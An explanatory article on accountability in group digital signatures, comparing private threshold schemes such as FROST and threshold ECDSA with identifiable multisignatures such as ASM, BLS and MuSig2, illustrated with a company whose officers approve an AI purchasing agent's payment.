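# Who approved it? Individual accountability in threshold signatures and multisignatures

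## Background: how a group approves something by digital signature

A digital signature is a short piece of data that lets anyone check that a particular secret key was used to approve a particular message. Banks, software publishers and cryptocurrency systems use signatures to authorize payments and releases. Many of them do not want one person's key to be enough, so they require at least t of n authorized people to approve, a rule called t-of-n approval. Two families of signature scheme support this rule. Private threshold signatures show that enough people approved but hide which ones, while identifiable multisignatures also show who they were. The difference matters mainly after a bad approval, because it determines whether anyone can tell from the signature who let the action through.

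Suppose an AI agent handles purchasing for a company. The agent proposes a payment of $4 million to a supplier, and company policy requires approval from any three of five officers (Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eli). The officers who approve a given payment are its quorum. An execution gate, the system that sends the money, holds the payment until it has checked that the approval is valid.

### Keys and signatures

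Each signer has two keys. The secret key is a large random number that the signer keeps private. The signer computes the public key from it, using a calculation that nobody knows how to reverse, and can share the public key freely. The signer uses the secret key to sign a message, and anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can check that the signature is valid. By the usual standard, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest set in the 1980s, a signature scheme is secure if an attacker who can get the signer to sign messages of the attacker's choice still cannot produce a valid signature on a message the signer never signed.

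Many group schemes build on one design, the Schnorr signature. Wuille, Nick and Ruffing (2020), in *Schnorr Signatures for secp256k1*, describe the version that Bitcoin uses. Everyone starts from the same public point G on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a number means adding the point to itself that many times, which a computer does quickly even for enormous numbers, while recovering the number from the result is infeasible. Ana's secret key is a number x, and her public key is the point P = xG. To sign a message m she takes these steps:

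1. She picks a fresh random number k and computes R = kG.
2. She computes e = H(P, R, m), where H is a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a number and gives an unpredictably different number if any part of the input changes.
3. She computes s = k + ex and publishes the pair (R, s) as her signature.

The gate recomputes e and checks that sG = R + eP. A correctly computed signature passes because sG = (k + ex)G = kG + e(xG) = R + eP.

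A forger who knew e in advance could forge a signature by choosing any s and setting R = sG − eP. The hash prevents this because e depends on R, so the forger has to fix R before learning e. Ana also has to protect k as carefully as her private key x. If she uses the same k for two messages, subtracting one signature from the other gives s − s′ = (e − e′)x, and anyone can divide by e − e′ to find x.

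Wuille and colleagues include the public key P in the hash e to stop anyone from turning a signature under one key into a signature under another. If e covered only R and m, anyone could take Ana's signature (R, s), choose a number a, add ae to s, and obtain a valid signature on the same message under the public key P + aG. It would then look as if someone had approved the payment with that key, even if no one had ever signed anything with it.

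Schnorr signatures can also be added together. If Ana and Ben compute a common e from the sum of their R values and the sum of their public keys, the sum of their two s values passes the check against the summed key. The combined signature is no longer than one person's. Threshold signatures and multisignatures both use this property, but plain addition is unsafe if Ben can choose his key after seeing Ana's, so working protocols add protections.

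### Any three of five

The most direct way to enforce the company's rule is to give every officer an ordinary key pair. The gate keeps a list of the five public keys and releases the payment once it has valid signatures from three officers. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022), call this the trivial scheme and note that it is widely used in Bitcoin. Its drawback is that each additional approver adds a signature to store and check.

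The alternative is to give the company one signing key and split it among the officers. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how. Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. To require three officers, someone draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret key, so that the key is the polynomial's constant term. Each officer receives a key share, which is the height of the curve at one position. Ana gets the height at 1, Ben at 2, and so on to Eli at 5. Any three officers have enough points to redraw the curve and read off the key. Two officers learn nothing about the key, because every possible key fits their two points equally well. In general, requiring t officers takes a polynomial of degree t − 1.

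For example, suppose the arithmetic wraps round at 31, the key is 11, and the curve is 11 + 5z + 2z². The shares held by Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eli are then 18, 29, 13, 1 and 24. Ana, Ben and Chloe recover the key as 3·18 − 3·29 + 13 = −20, which wraps round to 11. Chloe, Dev and Eli need different multipliers because they hold different positions on the curve. They compute 10·13 − 15·1 + 6·24 = 259, which also wraps round to 11. Both trios get the same key, so the key doesn't show which trio recovered it.

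Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card holding one share of the signing key. The signing device rebuilds the key from any three cards, signs the cheque, and then destroys the key. A dishonest executive therefore needs two accomplices to forge a signature.

The key is vulnerable while it is being rebuilt. Yvo Desmedt and Yair Frankel objected ten years later that whoever receives all the shares may keep the key. Later threshold schemes never rebuild it. Each officer uses a key share to compute a partial signature, and a coordinator, which may be a person or a program, combines three of these into the final signature. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies FROST, which works this way and produces signatures that pass the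 same check as a signature from a single person.

### Two families

With separate keys, the gate enforces the three-of-five rule by counting signatures. It could also apply a more complex policy, such as requiring Ana's signature on anything above a million dollars. With a split key, the gate makes one check against one public key. The degree of the polynomial, which the gate has no access to, sets the three-of-five rule. Boneh and Komlo accordingly define a private threshold signature as one that reveals neither the quorum nor even the value of t.

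Some organizations want a signature to hide who signed. Boneh and Komlo describe a web server whose owner splits its key among several machines. A private signature hides from an attacker how many machines to break into and which of them are running. For payments, they prefer a signature that identifies the signers. If three of five bank executives must authorize a transfer and it turns out to be fraudulent, the signature should identify the three. If the five officers had used a private threshold signature for the $4 million, an investigator with no other evidence would face ten possible trios. Each officer belongs to six of them, so the signature alone couldn't show that any particular officer had signed. Blockchain Commons' *FROST vs MuSig2*, a tutorial for developers, labels FROST "deniable" and MuSig2, a Schnorr multisignature that requires every key holder to sign, "accountable".

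Multisignatures came first. Both *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) and *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* (Micali, Ohta and Reyzin, 2001) credit them to Itakura and Nakamura's *A public-key cryptosystem suitable for digital multisignatures* (1983). That design was slow for large groups because it needed as many rounds of communication as there were signers, and the time to check a signature also grew with the number of signers.

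Threshold research grew out of a different problem, which was how outsiders could write to a company in secret without knowing every employee's public key. Desmedt and Frankel (1990) addressed it in *Threshold cryptosystems*, presented at the CRYPTO conference in 1989, with a scheme that shares out the power to decrypt. The scheme does not produce signatures, but they say in the conclusion that they had recently found a threshold scheme for signing as well. At the 1991 conference, they presented threshold signatures based on RSA, an older signature system, in *Shared generation of authenticators and signatures*, and returned to the case of company cheques. They argued that one joint signature is better than several individual ones because it takes less bandwidth, less checking and a smaller directory of keys. However, the joint signature does not show which people approved the cheque.

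Micali and colleagues designed the accountable-subgroup multisignature (ASM), which is as short as a single Schnorr signature and proves to any verifier which subgroup signed. They also wanted a formal definition of what a multisignature should guarantee, because nobody had yet given one and other researchers had broken several proposed schemes.

The terminology in this literature is confusing. Boneh and Komlo use "threshold signature" for both threshold signatures and multisignatures, and distinguish private from accountable kinds. Their accountable threshold signature (ATS) is an identifiable multisignature that is valid only if at least t members signed.

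### What a record of approvers is for

A glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines accountability as the goal of tracing actions uniquely to whoever performed them. According to the entry, this supports deterrence, recovery after an incident and legal action, among other things. A record can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

Auditing means reconstructing what happened. If the supplier turns out not to exist, the company's auditor will want to know what the agent proposed, which officers approved it, in what order, and what was on their screens at the time. Auditors work with whatever evidence they can get, including server logs and interviews. A log that an administrator could have edited is still useful to an auditor who has no reason to suspect the administrator.

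Blaming someone, in the sense of proving their part to a third party, requires stronger evidence. Suppose the company tells its insurer that Chloe approved the payment. The insurer has to consider that the company may be blaming Chloe because it is convenient, and a log the company controls does little to rule that out. The insurer needs evidence which the company and the other four officers could not have fabricated, even together. Cryptographers use the term "framing" for producing evidence that someone signed when they did not.

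Deterrence works earlier, through what officers expect to happen if they approve something they should not. Micali and colleagues thought it plain that senior officers would sign away company assets to enrich themselves more often if they had a mathematical guarantee that nobody would learn their names. In 1989, Desmedt and Frankel had worried instead about holders of key shares knowing one another. They wrote that the temptation for t of them to collude "could be irresistible", and proposed that outsiders should know the holders only by pseudonyms and that partial results should travel untraceably. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because Micali and colleagues want people to know afterwards who signed, while Desmedt and Frankel want to make it hard for would-be conspirators to find each other beforehand. Neither paper offers evidence about how real officers behave.

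Deterrence also doesn't always require identifying the violator. Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011), in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, call someone accountable to a policy if breaking it carries some chance of punishment, where punishment means ending up worse off than without the violation. One of their examples is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. A bidder who departs from honest bidding can end up worse off under these rules even if nobody identifies that bidder or notices the departure. A cruder option for the company would be to cut all five officers' bonuses after any fraudulent payment. This would punish the three who signed without anyone having to identify them, but it would also punish the two who had no part in it.

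### A key is not a person

Each of these schemes attributes an approval to a key. A signature alone can't show who used the key or whether that person knew what they were approving. Boneh and Komlo make this distinction when they write that tracing a signature yields the signers "whose keys must have been used".

Part of that step is keeping an accurate list of which public key belongs to whom. If the list has the wrong key for Dev, a valid signature will be attributed to the wrong officer. Micali and colleagues explicitly leave the authenticity of public keys outside their definition. The usual remedy is a public-key infrastructure (PKI), in which a certificate authority issues certificates linking names to keys. A certificate for Dev's key does not show that Dev may approve $4 million. Ellison and Schneier (2000), in *Risks of PKI*, doubted how far commerce could rely on such systems, and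 singled out "non-repudiation", the idea that a signer cannot later deny a signature. Their longer *Ten Risks of PKI* (2000) adds that an authority may protect its own keys very well and still issue certificates that are not good enough for a million-dollar purchase order.

It is harder to establish what happened at the officer's end. Ana may have read the proposal closely. Ben may have pressed "approve" because of a misleading summary, or malicious software on his laptop may have pressed it for him. The gate receives a valid approval in each case. Connolly and colleagues recommend that applications check a message before signing it, so that signers do not become "signing oracles" that sign whatever arrives, but the protocol does not specify the checks, which depend on the application.

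The formal definitions have the same limit. Informally, Micali and colleagues promise proof that each member of the subgroup "stood behind" the message. Their theorem is that nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature naming an uncorrupted signer who never ran the signing protocol on that message with that subgroup. An officer whose secret key a thief has copied counts as corrupted, so the theorem does not protect her.

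## How FROST and threshold ECDSA remove the signers' identities

In FROST, the key-share holders together compute an ordinary Schnorr signature (R, s) under the group's public key P without any of them learning the secret key x. Each holder has a number that is used at several points in the calculation, but these numbers drop out when the coordinator adds the partial signatures.

In a small example, any two of three holders can sign, arithmetic wraps round at 11 (real systems use a number more than 70 digits long), and the key is 7. With t = 2 the curve is a straight line, say f(z) = 7 + 3z. Holders 1, 2 and 3 then have the shares 10, 2 and 5, and the public key is 7G.

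### Signing with FROST

Connolly and colleagues leave open how the holders get their shares, but describe one way in an appendix. A trusted dealer picks the curve, sends each holder a share privately, and publishes each of the curve's coefficients multiplied by G, here the points 7G and 3G. Holder 2, whose share is also 2, can then check it by confirming that 2G equals 7G + 2·3G, which is true because 13 wraps round to 2. The dealer has to delete the key and the shares afterwards. Holders who do not want to trust a dealer can run a distributed protocol that generates the shares without anyone knowing the key.

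A quorum then signs a message m in these steps:

1. Each signer i picks two fresh random numbers for one-time use, a hiding nonce dᵢ and a binding nonce bᵢ, and sends the coordinator the points Dᵢ = dᵢG and Bᵢ = bᵢG.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message and a list of the signers' numbers and points.
3. For each signer on the list, everyone computes a binding factor ρᵢ, which is a hash of the public key, the message, the whole list and that signer's number.
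4. Everyone adds up Dᵢ + ρᵢBᵢ over the list to get R, and computes e = H(P, R, m) as for any Schnorr signature.
5. Each signer works out a multiplier λᵢ, known as the Lagrange coefficient, and sends the coordinator the partial signature sᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢbᵢ + λᵢxᵢe, where xᵢ is the signer's key share. The signer then deletes both nonces.
6. The coordinator adds the partial signatures to get s, and publishes (R, s).

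The binding factors prevent a forgery that worked against earlier threshold Schnorr schemes. An attacker with fewer than t shares could open many signing sessions at once and choose a contribution to each R after seeing what the honest signers had contributed. The attacker could then combine the honest signers' partial signatures into a signature on a message those signers had never approved. In FROST, any change to the message or to anyone's points changes every binding factor unpredictably, so a partial signature from one session can't be used in another.

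The nonces also have to be random. Ed25519, a widely used Schnorr-type signature scheme, computes its nonce from the secret key and the message, so signing the same message twice gives the same signature. Connolly and colleagues warn that deriving nonces this way in a group would let an attacker recover the key. A dishonest co-signer could request the same message several times with different points, which would change e while the honest signer's nonces stayed the same. The repeated nonces would reveal the honest signer's share, much as reusing k exposes an ordinary secret key. FROST therefore makes each nonce by hashing the key share with 32 new random bytes.

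Lagrange coefficients are the multipliers that make a quorum's shares add up to the key, such as the 3, −3 and 1 that Ana, Ben and Chloe used to recover the company's key. Signer i's coefficient is the product of j/(j − i) over every other signer j. If holders 1 and 2 sign, their coefficients are 2/(2 − 1) = 2 and 1/(1 − 2) = −1. Their weighted shares add up to 2·10 − 2 = 18, which wraps round to 7. If holders 1 and 3 sign, holder 1's coefficient is 3/2, which equals 7 in this arithmetic because 2·7 = 14 wraps round to 3.

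### Where the signers' numbers drop out

The table shows how each possible pair of signers computes a signature. In this example, the combined nonce dᵢ + ρᵢbᵢ is 8 for the lower-numbered signer and 5 for the other. These add up to 13, which wraps to 2, so R = 2G for every pair. Since R, P and m are the same for every pair, e is too, and its value in this example is 4. Negative numbers are also wrapped, so −1 appears as 10.

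| Signers | Lagrange coefficients | Weighted shares | Sum of weighted shares | Partial signatures | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 10 | 9 and 9 | 7 | 0 and 8 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 and 5 | 4 and 3 | 7 | 2 and 6 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 and 9 | 6 and 1 | 7 | 10 and 9 | 8 |

The partial signatures differ from pair to pair, but all three pairs publish the same signature, (2G, 8). It passes the check because 2G + 4·7G = 30G, which equals 8G in this group.

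In general, adding the partial signatures gives s = k + ex, where k is the sum of the combined nonces. The Lagrange coefficients depend on who signed, but every quorum's weighted shares add up to the same x. The binding factors also depend on who signed, but they affect only k, and the random nonces make every value of k equally likely whoever signs. In the small example, 11 combinations of nonces add up to 2, and each pair of holders could have picked any of them, so the signature (2G, 8) gives no reason to suspect one pair more than another.

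Micali and colleagues give the same explanation for most threshold schemes. Signing implicitly reconstructs the polynomial, and afterwards nobody can tell which of its points the signers used.

Connolly and colleagues publish worked examples so that programmers can test their software. In each, holders 1 and 3 of a group of three sign the word "test". The Ed25519 example produces a 64-byte signature, the same length as any other Ed25519 signature, and standard Ed25519 software accepts it without any indication that a group was involved.

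### Any t holders can compute everyone else's share

If holders 1 and 2 show each other their shares, they can also extend the line to find holder 3's share. The step from 10 to 2 is −8, which wraps round to 3. Another step of 3 from 2 gives holder 3's share, 5.

The company's five officers are in the same position. Ana, Ben and Chloe hold the shares 18, 29 and 13, which are the heights of a parabola at 1, 2 and 3. Dev's share is the height at 4, which is 18 − 3·29 + 3·13 = −30 and wraps round to 1. By the same rule, Eli's share is the height at 5, which is 29 − 3·13 + 3·1 = −7 and wraps round to 24.

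Ordinary signing does not expose the shares, so the three would have to pool them deliberately. They could then compute anything that Dev could compute with his share, including a partial signature that passes the coordinator's check as his. If each officer had a separate key pair, the other four together could not compute Dev's key. A key share works well as permission to take part in signing, but it is weak evidence of identity because any t other holders can reproduce it.

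### Threshold ECDSA

Many systems cannot use Schnorr signatures because they accept only ECDSA, a long-standing US standard that the major blockchains use. An ECDSA signer also picks a random k and computes R = kG. The signature consists of r, which is the horizontal coordinate of R, and σ = (h + rx)/k, where h is a hash of the message.

An ECDSA signature is harder to share out than a Schnorr signature because it requires division. Schnorr signers only add their contributions, but ECDSA signers must divide by a k that nobody may know, since anyone who learned k could work out x. *Threshold ECDSA in Two Rounds* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how an earlier three-round protocol handles this, then shortens it to two rounds. Each signer starts with a number, and the quorum's numbers add up to x. With the weighted shares in the table, holders 1 and 3 would use 4 and 3. Each signer also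 picks a random part of k and a random part of a masking number γ.

The signers then run a sub-protocol in pairs, which gives each of them a piece of the product γk and a piece of γx without revealing k, x or γ to anyone. Each signer uses these pieces to compute two numbers and sends them. The signers' first numbers add up to γ(h + rx), and their second numbers add up to γk. Dividing the first total by the second cancels γ and leaves σ.

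The signers' identities disappear for the same reason as in FROST. The finished signature depends on the message, the key and k. The key is the same for every quorum, and k is a random total that any quorum could have produced.

*The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) describes a commercial example from BitGo, a company that safeguards cryptocurrency for clients and offers threshold wallets whose payments appear on the blockchain as single-key transactions. Standards bodies want this compatibility. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) invite designs whose outputs are interchangeable with those of ordinary algorithms, including ECDSA and the family to which Ed25519 belongs. An execution gate can therefore adopt a threshold scheme without changing its software, but the signature has no field for the approvers'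 names.

### What the privacy guarantee covers

Boneh and Komlo define privacy through a game between an attacker and a referee. The attacker chooses the number of holders and the value of t, and receives every holder's signing key. The referee secretly flips a coin once. The attacker then submits messages, each with two quorums of its choice. For each message, the referee returns a signature made by the first quorum if the coin came up heads, or by the second if it came up tails. The scheme is private if no feasible attacker can guess the result of the flip noticeably more than half the time.

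A second game covers outsiders, who have only the public key. The two quorums may differ in size, and the attacker must work out which of two values of t the group is using. Boneh and Komlo do not try to hide the total number of holders, because an organization can disguise it by generating keys that nobody uses.

Even someone with every key share learns nothing about the quorum. In the small example, this person can compute the key, 7, and recover k from the signature (2G, 8) as 8 − 4·7 = −20, which wraps round to 2. But 2 is only the total of the nonces, and every pair of holders was equally likely to produce it. If the nonces depended only on the shares and the message, this person could recompute them for each pair and see which pair fitted, but 32 random bytes also go into every nonce.

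The guarantee covers the signature but not the signing process. The coordinator knows whose partial signatures it combined, and Boneh and Komlo note that signers can often recognise a signature they helped to make by using the random numbers they chose when signing. Connolly and colleagues say that FROST does not aim to protect metadata, so someone watching the network might see which officers' machines were in contact with the coordinator.

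### Why an organization might want this

Boneh and Komlo's two main examples are the web server and an organization that keeps digital assets on a public ledger, where anyone can read the signature on each transfer. If the organization used an identifiable multisignature, competitors and thieves could see how many trustees have to approve a transfer and which of them approved each one. With a private threshold signature, they would see only one key and one signature.

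These are reasons to hide information from outsiders, but the signature also hides it from the organization's own auditor. A company might want to keep its approval policy off a public ledger and still know who approved a fraudulent transfer.

### Why listing the names in the message fails

One possible fix is to keep the threshold scheme and require every message to name its approvers. The officers would then sign "pay the supplier $4 million, approved by Ana, Ben and Chloe", and changing the names later would invalidate the signature.

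Micali and colleagues considered this in 2001 and called it a "non-solution". Their example is a group of six people, a to f, any three of whom can sign. If a, b and c want to approve something without taking responsibility, they can write that d, e and f approved it. The signature is valid because three people did sign, and verifying it doesn't show whether they are the three on the list. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* (2024), also warn that a quorum can frame the members of a different quorum by signing a message that names them.

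Requiring a majority helps only a little. Any two groups of three drawn from five officers have at least one member in common, so if the gate requires three names, at least one of them is genuine. In general, when t of n officers must sign, at least 2t − n of the t names are genuine. But Micali and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which ones. If the payment lists Chloe, Dev and Eli, the real signers might be Ana, Ben and any one of those three, so an investigator would know that up to two of the listed officers might be innocent, but not which.

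The list has some value if at least one signer is honest. Suppose Ana and Ben are corrupt and have used a plausible invoice to persuade Chloe to approve the payment. Chloe would presumably refuse to sign a message that named Dev in place of Ben, so the list would be accurate. It is unreliable when all three signers are corrupt, or when the honest one does not read the list. Nobody can tell from the signature whether either of these happened.

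A 64-byte signature has enough room to identify which three of five officers signed. Boneh and colleagues calculate that a signature which identifies its quorum needs at least log₂ of the number of possible quorums, in bits. Five officers can form ten quorums of three, which takes four bits, and the signature has 512. For 500 signers out of 1,000, the minimum is 995 bits, so a 64-byte signature could not identify them. The company's problem is that any three officers control what the group key signs, including any statement about who they are.

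In a 2019 talk, *Threshold signatures and accountability*, Poelstra suggested a stronger variant. The signers also sign the message with individual keys, and they build R so that it commits them to those individual signatures. The result still looks like an ordinary threshold signature, but an honest signer can later reveal the individual signatures and show that R matches them. This solves the framing problem, because Dev's name could not appear without Dev's key. However, when an audience member asked whether the other signers could be forced to include the commitment, Poelstra said no. The signature is valid whatever they commit to, even if they commit to nothing, so three corrupt officers would leave the commitment out.

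### Why someone who did not sign cannot prove it

Officers who had no part in the fraud also have trouble proving it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe approved the payment while Dev was on holiday. Giving the investigator his key share would not help Dev, because the signature is equally consistent with quorums that include that share and quorums that don't. Handing over every nonce stored on his device would prove little. FROST signers are supposed to delete their nonces after use, so a guilty officer's device would also lack the one used for the payment.

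Poelstra raised this as an open question, using the example of an escrow in which any two of three parties can release the money. If two of them sign, the third cannot prove that they were not involved. One listener thought the Lagrange coefficients might help, since they differ between quorums. Poelstra replied that the final signature is the same whichever coefficients the signers used, as the rows of the table illustrate.

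Dev may still have an alibi from outside the cryptography, such as a building's access records or a share locked in a bank vault, and it could persuade an auditor. With separate keys he would not need one, because the approval would consist of three signatures, none of which would verify under his public key.

The same gap causes trouble even when everyone in the organization is honest. Poelstra describes a wallet that needs two of three keys, one of which is a "cold" key kept offline for safety. If a thief empties the wallet, the owner would urgently want to know whether the thief used the two everyday keys or obtained the cold one. A private threshold signature looks the same in both cases, so the owner cannot learn from it whether the offline storage has failed.

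## How multisignatures record each approver

If the owner of that wallet had used three separate keys instead of three shares of one key, the signatures on the stolen payment would show whether the thief had the cold key. The company's officers can get the same information by signing separately. In the simplest design, Ana, Ben and Chloe each sign a message containing the payment and a list of the people approving it. The gate releases the money if the list has at least three names and everyone on it has validly signed that message.

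Adding a list of names to a threshold signature did little to show who had approved, because any three officers could list anyone they liked. With a multisignature, they can't list Dev without a signature that verifies under Dev's public key.

Micali and colleagues regard this design as ideal except for its inefficiency, and they define an ASM as a more efficient scheme with the same properties. The first property is flexibility, which means that any subgroup can sign and the verifier decides whether that subgroup is sufficient. A company could, for example, accept either the chief executive or any three senior vice-presidents. The second is accountability, which means that anyone can identify the signers from the signed document without help from a trusted third party. This excludes schemes in which only a manager with a special key can identify the signer. Micali and colleagues object that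 someone avoiding accountability could "eliminate" the manager, for example by destroying its computer.

The definition of an ASM sets no minimum number of signers. Boneh and Komlo turn an ASM into an ATS by including t in the public key and making the verification algorithm reject any signature with fewer than t signers. In an ATS, anyone with the public key can trace a signature to its signers, and the coordinator holds no secrets.

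### What the attacker may do

Micali and colleagues assume a powerful attacker in their security game. The attacker can read, change or block any message between the officers, and send messages in anyone's name. The attacker can also take over any officer at any time and learn everything stored on that officer's device. Honest officers will sign any message the attacker chooses, with any list of co-signers, and the attacker can give them false public keys for those co-signers.

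To win, the attacker must produce a message, a list and a valid signature. The list must include an honest officer whom the attacker never asked to sign that message with that list. Suppose the attacker controls everyone except Eli, and has persuaded Eli to approve a $400 order with Ana and Ben. If the scheme is secure, the attacker can't produce a signature that names Eli as an approver of the $4 million payment, or one that names Eli, Chloe and Dev as the approvers of the $400 order.

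The definition allows a signing attempt to fail. Any officer on the list can block it by not responding, and the others then have to start again with a different list.

### One signature from several keys

Micali and colleagues build their ASM from Schnorr signatures, which the officers can add together. If L is the list of signers, they sign a message m in three rounds:

1. Each officer on the list picks a fresh random number kᵢ and sends the coordinator the point Rᵢ = kᵢG.
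2. The coordinator adds these points to get R, and sends R to everyone on the list.
3. Each officer computes e = H(R, m, L) and returns the partial signature sᵢ = kᵢ + exᵢ, where xᵢ is that officer's own secret key.

The coordinator adds the partial signatures to get s and publishes (R, s) with the list. The coordinator needs no secret, so any officer can do this job. The gate adds the public keys of everyone on the list to get a combined key Y, recomputes e, and checks that sG = R + eY.

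For example, suppose the arithmetic wraps round at 11 again, and the secret keys of Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eli are 3, 9, 4, 8 and 1. Ana, Ben and Chloe pick the random numbers 6, 2 and 10, which add up to 18 and wrap round to 7, so R = 7G. If e is 4, their partial signatures are 7, 5 and 4, which add up to 16 and wrap round to 5, so s = 5. Their secret keys also add up to 16, so the gate computes Y as 5G. The signature passes because 7G + 4·5G = 27G, which wraps round to 5G, the same as sG.

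If someone replaces the list with "Chloe, Dev, Eli", the gate adds a different set of public keys and gets Y = 2G. The hash covers the list, so e changes too, perhaps to 9. The right-hand side becomes 7G + 9·2G = 25G, which equals 3G, and the gate rejects the signature.

In FROST, every quorum's weighted shares add up to the same key, so the quorum disappears from the result. With separate keys, each trio has its own total, and the gate can only compute the right one from the right list. (Two trios could easily share a total in arithmetic that wraps at 11, but with real keys the chance is negligible.)

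In Micali and colleagues' scheme, an officer can't begin a second signing session until the first has finished or failed, because the security proof doesn't work for overlapping sessions. If the purchasing agent proposes twenty payments at once, Ana has to sign them one after another.

### Why the list belongs in the signed message

The gate needs the list to determine which public keys to add, but the officers could in principle sign only the payment. Micali and colleagues have two reasons for making them sign the list as well.

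Each approver should know who shares the responsibility. Chloe might approve the payment because she believes that Ben, who knows the supplier, is approving it too. Some attacks on earlier multisignatures gave a signer false information about the co-signers without forging anything. If Chloe has signed a list that includes Ben, nobody can use her partial signature with any other list. This protects her even if her laptop has the wrong public key for Ben, because the gate uses its own directory. As long as Ben is honest, the gate will accept the signature only if he took part.

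Signing the list of signers also guards against a dishonest coordinator. Suppose Eli wants the payment to go through but doesn't want his name on it. If the officers signed only the payment, he could give his signature to a friendly coordinator to use only if needed. If only Ana and Ben signed, the coordinator would add Eli's signature to reach three. If Chloe signed as well, the coordinator would leave Eli's out. Micali and colleagues call this coordinator a "guardian angel". The scheme fails when everyone signs the list, because the others' signatures on a list that includes Eli can't be used without his.

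The coordinator could still ask around first, learn that Chloe is willing to sign, and propose a list without Eli. Eli would then have promised his support without signing anything, so an auditor would have to learn of his part from messages or interviews.

Signing the list also forces the officers to settle who will sign before any of them does. If Chloe loses her connection after Ana and Ben have sent their partial signatures, they have to start again with someone else. Micali and colleagues left open the problem of finding a compact, provably secure scheme in which the coordinator could draw up the list after the signatures arrived. Boldyreva (2003) solved it two years later in *Threshold Signatures, Multisignatures and Blind Signatures Based on the Gap-Diffie-Hellman-Group Signature Scheme*.

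### BLS signatures and a bitmap

Boldyreva used BLS signatures, which Boneh, Lynn and Shacham had recently invented. These signatures rely on a pairing, a function of two curve points that lets a multiplier move from one point to the other, so that pair(xU, V) = pair(U, xV). To sign m, Ana hashes it to a curve point H(m) and multiplies that point by her secret key x to get σ = xH(m). The gate checks that pair(σ, G) = pair(H(m), P), where P = xG is her public key. The two sides are equal because pair(xH(m), G) = pair(H(m), xG).

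Officers can sign without generating a random number or exchanging messages with each other. Each officer who approves sends one signature, and the coordinator adds up the signatures that arrive. A bitmap with one bit per officer records who signed, so 11100 means Ana, Ben and Chloe. The gate adds the public keys of the officers marked 1 and runs the check once. If someone changes the bitmap to 00111, the gate adds the wrong keys and the check fails.

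*Compact Multi-signatures for Smaller Blockchains* (Boneh, Drijvers and Neven, 2018) points out that anyone can add the signatures together, even long after the signers have gone offline, which suits large groups whose members are rarely all online at once. BLS multisignatures are the most widely used kind in proof-of-stake blockchains, according to *Accountable Multi-Signatures with Constant Size Public Keys* (Boneh, Partap and Waters). Members of these blockchains deposit money and vote on new blocks. If members sign something they should not have, the bitmap shows whose deposits to confiscate.

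However, someone who signed can again be left out of the record. If four officers sign the payment, the coordinator can leave out Eli's signature and publish a valid approval from the other three. Even after the coordinator has published a total for all four, anyone who has Eli's individual signature can subtract it and change his bit to 0. A shorter note by Boneh, Drijvers and Neven, *BLS Multi-Signatures With Public-Key Aggregation* (2018), describes this kind of subtraction as a convenience, because a Bitcoin node could remove signatures it had already checked from a block's combined signature and then check only the rest. For an approval record, it means that a BLS multisignature proves that everyone marked 1 in the bitmap signed, but doesn't prove that nobody else did.

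The officers can fix this by signing the payment and the list together, as in the simplest design. They all sign the same text, so the coordinator can still add their signatures, and the gate rejects any approval whose bitmap doesn't match the signed list. But the officers must again agree on the quorum in advance. *Pairing-based Accountable Subgroup Multi-signatures with Verifiable Group Setup* (Ağırtaş and Yayla, 2022) presents three schemes, one that fixes the subgroup before anyone signs and two that leave it open. In one of the open schemes, a designated coordinator authenticates the subgroup and so could protect a favored signer.

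A gate that checks BLS multisignatures in Boldyreva's way needs every officer's public key. Boneh, Drijvers and Neven designed an ASM whose gate stores only one combined key for the whole group. For each position in the bitmap, all five officers must first jointly sign a statement that the position belongs to their group. The joint signature on position 4 becomes Dev's membership key. To approve a payment, Dev adds this key to his BLS signature and sends the sum to the coordinator. The coordinator adds up the quorum's contributions and publishes the total with the sum of the quorum's public keys. For the bitmap 11100, the gate accepts the total only if it contains both the quorum's signatures on the payment and the membership keys for positions 1, 2 and 3.

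The other four officers can't compute Dev's membership key because he contributes one piece of it and never sends that piece to anyone. In FROST, any three officers could have computed Dev's share.

### MuSig2 with a key for each quorum

Bitcoin accepts Schnorr signatures but not BLS signatures, so Bitcoin wallets record their approvers differently. *BIP 327* (bips.dev) specifies MuSig2, which combines the public keys of a fixed set of signers into one key. All of them must sign, and the resulting signature passes Bitcoin's ordinary Schnorr check. The company could make a combined key for each of the ten possible trios. A valid signature under the combined key of Ana, Ben and Chloe shows that those three approved.

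The company can arrange the ten keys in a Merkle tree so that the gate stores only one hash. The tree hashes the keys in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. The gate stores this root. To approve a payment, a trio supplies its combined key, a signature, and the hashes needed to recompute the root from that key, which number at most four for ten keys. The trio can't substitute a key that isn't in the tree, because the result would not match the stored root.

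Blockchain Commons says that even in this arrangement one can always see exactly who signed, but this requires knowing the officers' individual public keys. Anyone who has them can recompute the ten combined keys and find the one that matches. An observer who sees only the payment cannot tell whose keys went into the combined key. This might be useful to a company that wants to hide its approvers from competitors but identify them to its auditor, provided it never publishes the five keys.

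The coordinator can't leave anyone out, either. Bitcoin's Schnorr signatures include the public key in the hash e, and here that key is the quorum's combined key. Like the list in the scheme of Micali and colleagues, the combined key makes a partial signature for one quorum useless to another.

BitGo has built a wallet this way and describes the design on the website of Bitcoin Optech, which publishes technical material about Bitcoin. The wallet has three keys, one held by the customer, one by BitGo and one kept as a backup, and any two can authorize a payment. The customer and BitGo sign together most often, so their combined key is the wallet's main key. Payments that need the backup key must use another branch of the tree. After a theft, the owner could see from the branch whether the thief had used the backup key.

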